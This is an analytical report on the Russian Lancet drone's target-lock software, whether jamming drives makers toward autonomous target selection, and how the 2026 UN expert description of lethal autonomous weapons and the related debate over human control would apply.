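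He gave a different account the next day, saying that Russia had sent 40 Lancets towards Kyiv with extra batteries in place of their warheads, launching from the nearest point in a favourable wind, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister advisor* (2026). Some Shaheds also carried Lancet fragments. A few Lancets got through and did no damage. Beskrestnov thought the purpose was to give Russian leaders and the public a picture of a Lancet in Kyiv. He also said that the drones could be controlled by radio at that distance while they stayed high, but not for an attack on a ground target.

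Beskrestnov's second account explains how a short-range drone could fly so far. It also leaves little reason to assume that software chose a target, because a Lancet without a warhead can reach a city by following a route. But he did not publish the evidence for the figure of 40, and the day before he had been confident that the flight was impossible.

On 23 March Ukraine's military intelligence agency confirmed that the drone was a Lancet. It said Ukrainian forces had shot it down over Kyiv and that its presence there might mean Russia had upgraded the weapon. The confirmation contradicts Beskrestnov's first claim that no Lancet could reach Kyiv, but the agency's statement fits his second account, because a larger battery is also an upgrade.

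In its general description of the Lancet, the agency said that an operator guides the drone in real time, while Russia is trying to add autonomous features with AI computing modules. English reports describe those features differently. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* refers to "elements of autonomous targeting", while Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* translates the phrase as "autonomous guidance elements". "Targeting" could include target selection, whereas "guidance" may mean only navigation or target lock. The narrower reading is safer because an operator still guides the drone.

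Wreckage is good evidence of what Russia built and where it got the parts. The agency identified 62 electronic components in the Lancet and a smaller drone called the Scalpel, most of them foreign. The president's sanctions envoy had estimated that each of the Kyiv Lancets probably contained at least 50 Western-made parts, according to NV's *Ukraine’s intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone*. The AI module is harder to interpret. Israel Noticias notes that a civilian camera drone, the Skydio 2, follows people and avoids obstacles using the same kind of module found in earlier Lancets. Investigators would need the software, and probably records of how the crew had set it up, to learn what the drone could do without an operator.

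### IRRA and the operator's confirmation

In May 2026 ZALA credited IRRA with a series of strikes near the Ukrainian towns of Pokrovsk and Dobropillia. The targets included a tank, two radars, three pickup trucks and a minivan, according to www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026). The article also claimed that IRRA kept the drone accurate despite electronic warfare. The videos may show that the Lancets hit these vehicles, but they don't show what IRRA contributed. A minivan looks civilian, for example, so either a person or software had to judge from other information that it was a military target, and the footage cannot show which.

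ZALA gave its clearest account of IRRA in June, at a naval exhibition. In a statement to TASS, carried by Lenta.ru, the company said that IRRA marks possible targets and that, once the operator confirms one, the software locks onto it and follows it. If the link then breaks, the company said, the Lancet can still finish the attack.

The first step is target recognition, or at least software that picks out likely objects. The operator then selects the target by confirming it, and the rest is target lock. On this account, the Lancet falls outside the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. Lenta.ru, however, reported in its headline that the Lancet could complete an attack "without human participation". Vesti reported the same statement without mentioning confirmation, so anyone who read only that version could easily conclude that the operator was no longer needed.

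ZALA's statement is also more believable than most of its advertising, because the company admits that the system needs a person, and because this matches both the lock seen in the 2023 videos and the military intelligence agency's finding that an operator guides the drone. But the statement doesn't show how well IRRA works, and ZALA has published no figures on how often the system marks the wrong object or loses a lock.

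The operator's role may also be smaller than "confirmation" suggests. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Molfar Intelligence Institute study of Russian autonomous weapons, relays a warning from researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that operators may trust target-proposing software over their own judgement, especially when its suggestions arrive quickly. A Lancet operator could face this risk when the drone has only a few minutes of flight time left and the software has already drawn a box around a vehicle. Nobody outside the Russian military appears to know how often operators reject the targets IRRA marks.

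Later claims have added little about whether the drone or a person decides what to attack. In August, Lenta.ru reported a pro-war Telegram channel's guess, based on "indirect signs" in a strike video, that the Lancet takes several measurements of an object and then classifies it as suitable for attack. In November ZALA presented Arsenal, an onboard system that it said could search for, classify and track objects and would fit all its drones. According to Lenta.ru, Arsenal also displays the speed, size and direction of moving objects on a screen, which suggests that ZALA still expects a person to be watching.

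ZALA's June statement covers what happens if the link breaks after the operator has confirmed a target. It doesn't cover what the Lancet does if the link breaks earlier, when IRRA has marked several vehicles and nobody has chosen one. The drone might keep circling, crash, or select a target itself. Molfar argues that existing hardware and software can already carry out every step without an operator, so keeping the operator's confirmation is a choice. Molfar is discussing Russian weapons in general, but if the argument holds for the Lancet, ZALA could remove the confirmation with a software update that would be very hard to detect from strike videos or a list of parts.

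## Does jamming push makers toward less human control?

The argument that jamming pushes makers toward less human control starts with the control link. Jamming cuts the link, and a drone that needs it fails. Makers therefore add onboard guidance so the drone can finish its attack anyway, and people then decide less about what it hits. This last step is the weakest, because "onboard guidance" can mean target lock, where a person has already chosen the target, or target selection, where the drone chooses it.

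### Who makes the argument

Matthew Corbett, a US Army lieutenant colonel who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, sets out most of the argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that jamming makes most drones ineffective because they depend on an operator for steering, navigation and aiming, so armies need drones that can carry on alone. He proposes loading a drone with its commander's priorities before launch. But when the drone in his example loses its link and then finds a target, it flies back towards its operator until it regains contact and can report the target, rather than attacking on its own.

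Researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS write in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses have pushed Russia to field drones that select targets without outside communication. They drew on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Their evidence for target selection comes from a drone called the V2U, not from the Lancet.

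The boldest wording appears in RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026), a republished LinkedIn post warning that "we are accelerating the development of AI-driven weapons" by getting better at jamming. The foundation lobbies for navigation systems that can withstand interference, and the post is mostly about satellite navigation. The post's example is a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored maps and then locks onto a target by sight. A drone can do both without choosing its own target, so the example doesn't support the post's conclusion that people are dropping out of the decision.

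Companies that sell onboard guidance also make a version of this argument. ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm profiled in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, sells a module that it says keeps a drone on target under heavy jamming. ZALA makes a similar claim about the Lancet. Both firms profit if buyers believe that jamming makes such software necessary.

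### Other ways around a jammer

ZALA's first known response to a weak radio link was a relay drone, which keeps the operator in control until late in the attack. A maker can also build a better radio. The American company Skydio sent reconnaissance drones to Ukraine that struggled against Russian jamming. Its staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and its next model resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. Skydio also improved the drone's target recognition, but the drone is mainly for reconnaissance, so people still decide what to do about anything it finds.

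Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link and keeps the operator in control until impact. However, CSIS notes that long cables add weight, which reduces payload and endurance. A Lancet attacking a gun 40 km away would have to carry at least 40 km of cable, so fibre-optic control suits shorter-range drones better.

The cheapest response to jamming may be to accept the loss of some drones. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense in 2024 that neither side was paying for better protection against jamming, because it would make drones too expensive to buy in the numbers needed. Both preferred to buy many and count on some getting through. For the same reason, she doubted that onboard AI would spread widely during the war.

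The Molniya, a simple winged drone that Russia now uses alongside the Lancet, has made that objection partly outdated. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version now comes with basic AI. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, and versions with better optics and a satellite connection cost about $5,000. CSIS estimates that a Lancet costs around $50,000, while Oryx estimates $35,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

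The Molniya's software follows an object the operator has locked onto and continues the attack if the link fails. It doesn't identify the type of object. The drone is therefore good evidence that jamming encourages makers to add onboard guidance, and that they can do so cheaply while leaving the choice of target to a person.

### Motives besides jamming

In 2019, before Ukraine faced any Lancets, Kalashnikov was advertising one that could find its own targets. Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes. Jamming therefore can't have given makers the idea for this software. It may explain why armies began to buy the software and send it to the front, but the timing would look similar if the technology had simply become good and cheap enough by then.

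Armies also want autonomy so that they need fewer soldiers and can put them at less risk. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that replacing soldiers at the front with machines was an existential need, given Russia's larger numbers. Software doesn't get tired, and it takes over some of the hardest flying. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Breaking Defense pointed out that quickly trained conscripts could then replace scarce skilled pilots, and one person might oversee a whole group of drones. An operator who transmits less is also harder for the enemy to locate and attack. Armies would still have all these reasons to want autonomy if jamming ended, and they would still need it when hills block a drone's radio link.

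According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS attributes the gain to less dependence on both the radio link and the operator's skill, so these figures don't show how much of it comes from defeating jammers.

### Whether decoys push the other way

Ukraine's decoys give Russian makers some reason to keep a person involved. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that machine-vision software had proven even easier to deceive than Russian operators. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software but also credits AI with spotting decoys that deceive the human eye. Both could be true, since software might beat a tired operator on decoys that resemble its training pictures and then fail on a new design. CSIS notes that the models need constant updates as each side changes its methods.

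Decoys matter less to target lock, because the operator has already chosen the object when the software takes over. Their effect on target selection probably depends on the drone's price. A Lancet that hits a plywood howitzer wastes tens of thousands of dollars, but an army with very cheap drones can afford many such mistakes. Alexander Kott, a former US Army scientist, told Breaking Defense that in many cases "20 percent is good enough" for an army at war.

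Decoys also give makers a reason to fix only the errors that waste a weapon. If software mistakes a civilian van for a military one, the attacker loses no more than it would on a real target. Software improved to avoid decoys isn't necessarily safer for civilians.

### The V2U and Ukraine's own drones

The V2U, a Russian attack drone with an estimated range of 40 to 60 km, is the best evidence that jamming pushes makers toward less human control. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, which could have connected them to an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communications, so there was no control signal to jam. They still carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS reports that this software searches for and selects targets, and concludes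 that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

The evidence that the drone lacks a modem is stronger than the evidence for how it chooses targets. A drone without a link could also fly to fixed coordinates or look for one object that somebody marked before launch. In CSIS's most alarming example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Ukraine was still finding modems in V2Us over the next two months, so an operator may have played some part in that attack.

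Jamming is a plausible reason for removing the modem, though leaving it out also saves money and weight. ZALA faces the same Ukrainian jamming but has not gone as far. CSIS judges that the Lancet still works with a human in the loop. One operator said in an interview that for the final approach he switches on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone thought a person had steered it to the end. The relay drone may explain some of the difference, because a Lancet crew with a working relay has less need for a weapon that can choose targets on its own.

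Ukrainian makers face Russian jamming and describe similar aims. ZIR's module can detect a target and lock onto it from about 1 km away, according to CSIS, and the company is working towards a drone that flies, finds a target and attacks it without help. The Russian and Ukrainian industries are both moving towards less human control under jamming, which gives some support to the argument that jamming is a cause. But Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also pushes its makers towards autonomy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of jamming from the effect of the shortage.

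When CSIS studied Ukraine's forces, people still made the decisions to attack, and the military's long-term plan was to automate as much of the rest as possible. In 2024 the military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small share of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

### Twelve seconds or ten minutes

Suppose a Lancet's operator confirms a howitzer as the target and the link breaks when the drone is a kilometre away. At 300 km/h, the drone hits 12 seconds later. In that time, the gun's crew could try to surrender, or a civilian could drive into the blast, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 170 metres in 12 seconds. The operator couldn't call off the attack in either case, but did look at that particular gun and its surroundings moments before the strike.

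Suppose the link breaks while the operator is still searching for a target, with ten minutes of flight left. At 110 km/h, the Lancet can cover about 18 km in that time. It could reach a village that never appeared on the operator's screen, or an area where Russian troops have replaced Ukrainian ones. If the software then selects a target, nobody has looked at it or judged what else the explosion might hit, and nobody can cancel the attack unless the link comes back. The crew's only control would be any limits they set before launch, such as a search area, a time limit or a list of target types.

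A maker could instead design the Lancet to respond to an early loss of its link by circling until contact returns, flying back to look for a signal, as the drone in Corbett's example does, or destroying itself in an empty field. The attacker would lose some strikes that software might have completed, and would lose more of them under heavier jamming.

Longer-range target lock makes the two situations less distinct. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones' target recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. A person still chooses the target, but a drone that locks on from 2 km away at the Lancet's cruising speed arrives a little over a minute later.

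### Is approval beforehand enough?

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The description covers weapons and other components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

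The chair explained the description shortly before the group adopted it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He or she said a weapon is taken outside the description when personnel determine a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not when they give the system a category of targets and let it choose within that category.

On that reading, the description probably doesn't cover a Lancet that finishes an attack on a confirmed howitzer, but it does cover one that loses its link and attacks any howitzer it finds. The chair's example suggests that it may not cover an intermediate case either, in which the operator picks out a battery of four guns and the software decides which one to hit.

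The word "capable" complicates the first case. The chair stressed that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A Lancet with an unused mode for selecting its own targets could count as autonomous even when an operator confirms the target. Sari adds that a system's components may be spread across a network. People on the ground currently choose the target, but a ZALA reconnaissance drone and a Lancet could count as one autonomous weapon if the first could recognise a target and the second could strike it with nobody in between.

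A weapon can fit the description and still be legal, but the experts' text prohibits using one whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep that rule. A ten-minute search by software is much harder to reconcile with it than a 12-second dive. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed safeguards including limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or make it self-destruct. A crew can't send a deactivation command over a jammed link, so a Lancet that had lost contact would need to deactivate or destroy itself automatically.

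Governments disagree about how much control a person must keep after launch. Turkey told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Russia wants states to decide for themselves what form human control takes and sees no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the meeting's automatic transcript. Having an operator confirm a particular howitzer would easily satisfy both governments, and having one approve a list of vehicle types before launch might too.

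Austria said at the same preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Both positions seem to rule out a Lancet that selects a target after losing its operator. It is less clear whether either would rule out autonomy in the last 12 seconds of an attack that a person had already confirmed.

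Sari considers the dispute in terms of an older duty to verify a target before attacking it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. An operator who confirms a howitzer can at least check what the drone is about to hit. If the link breaks before the operator does so, only the software can check, and the label "howitzer" doesn't show whether the gun's crew has surrendered.

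*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), a December post on the Red Cross's law blog, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban might not cover a drone programmed to look for howitzers, even though its strikes would often kill the crews.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The law of war still applies, but no treaty specifies what ZALA must design a Lancet to do when its link breaks before anyone has chosen a target.
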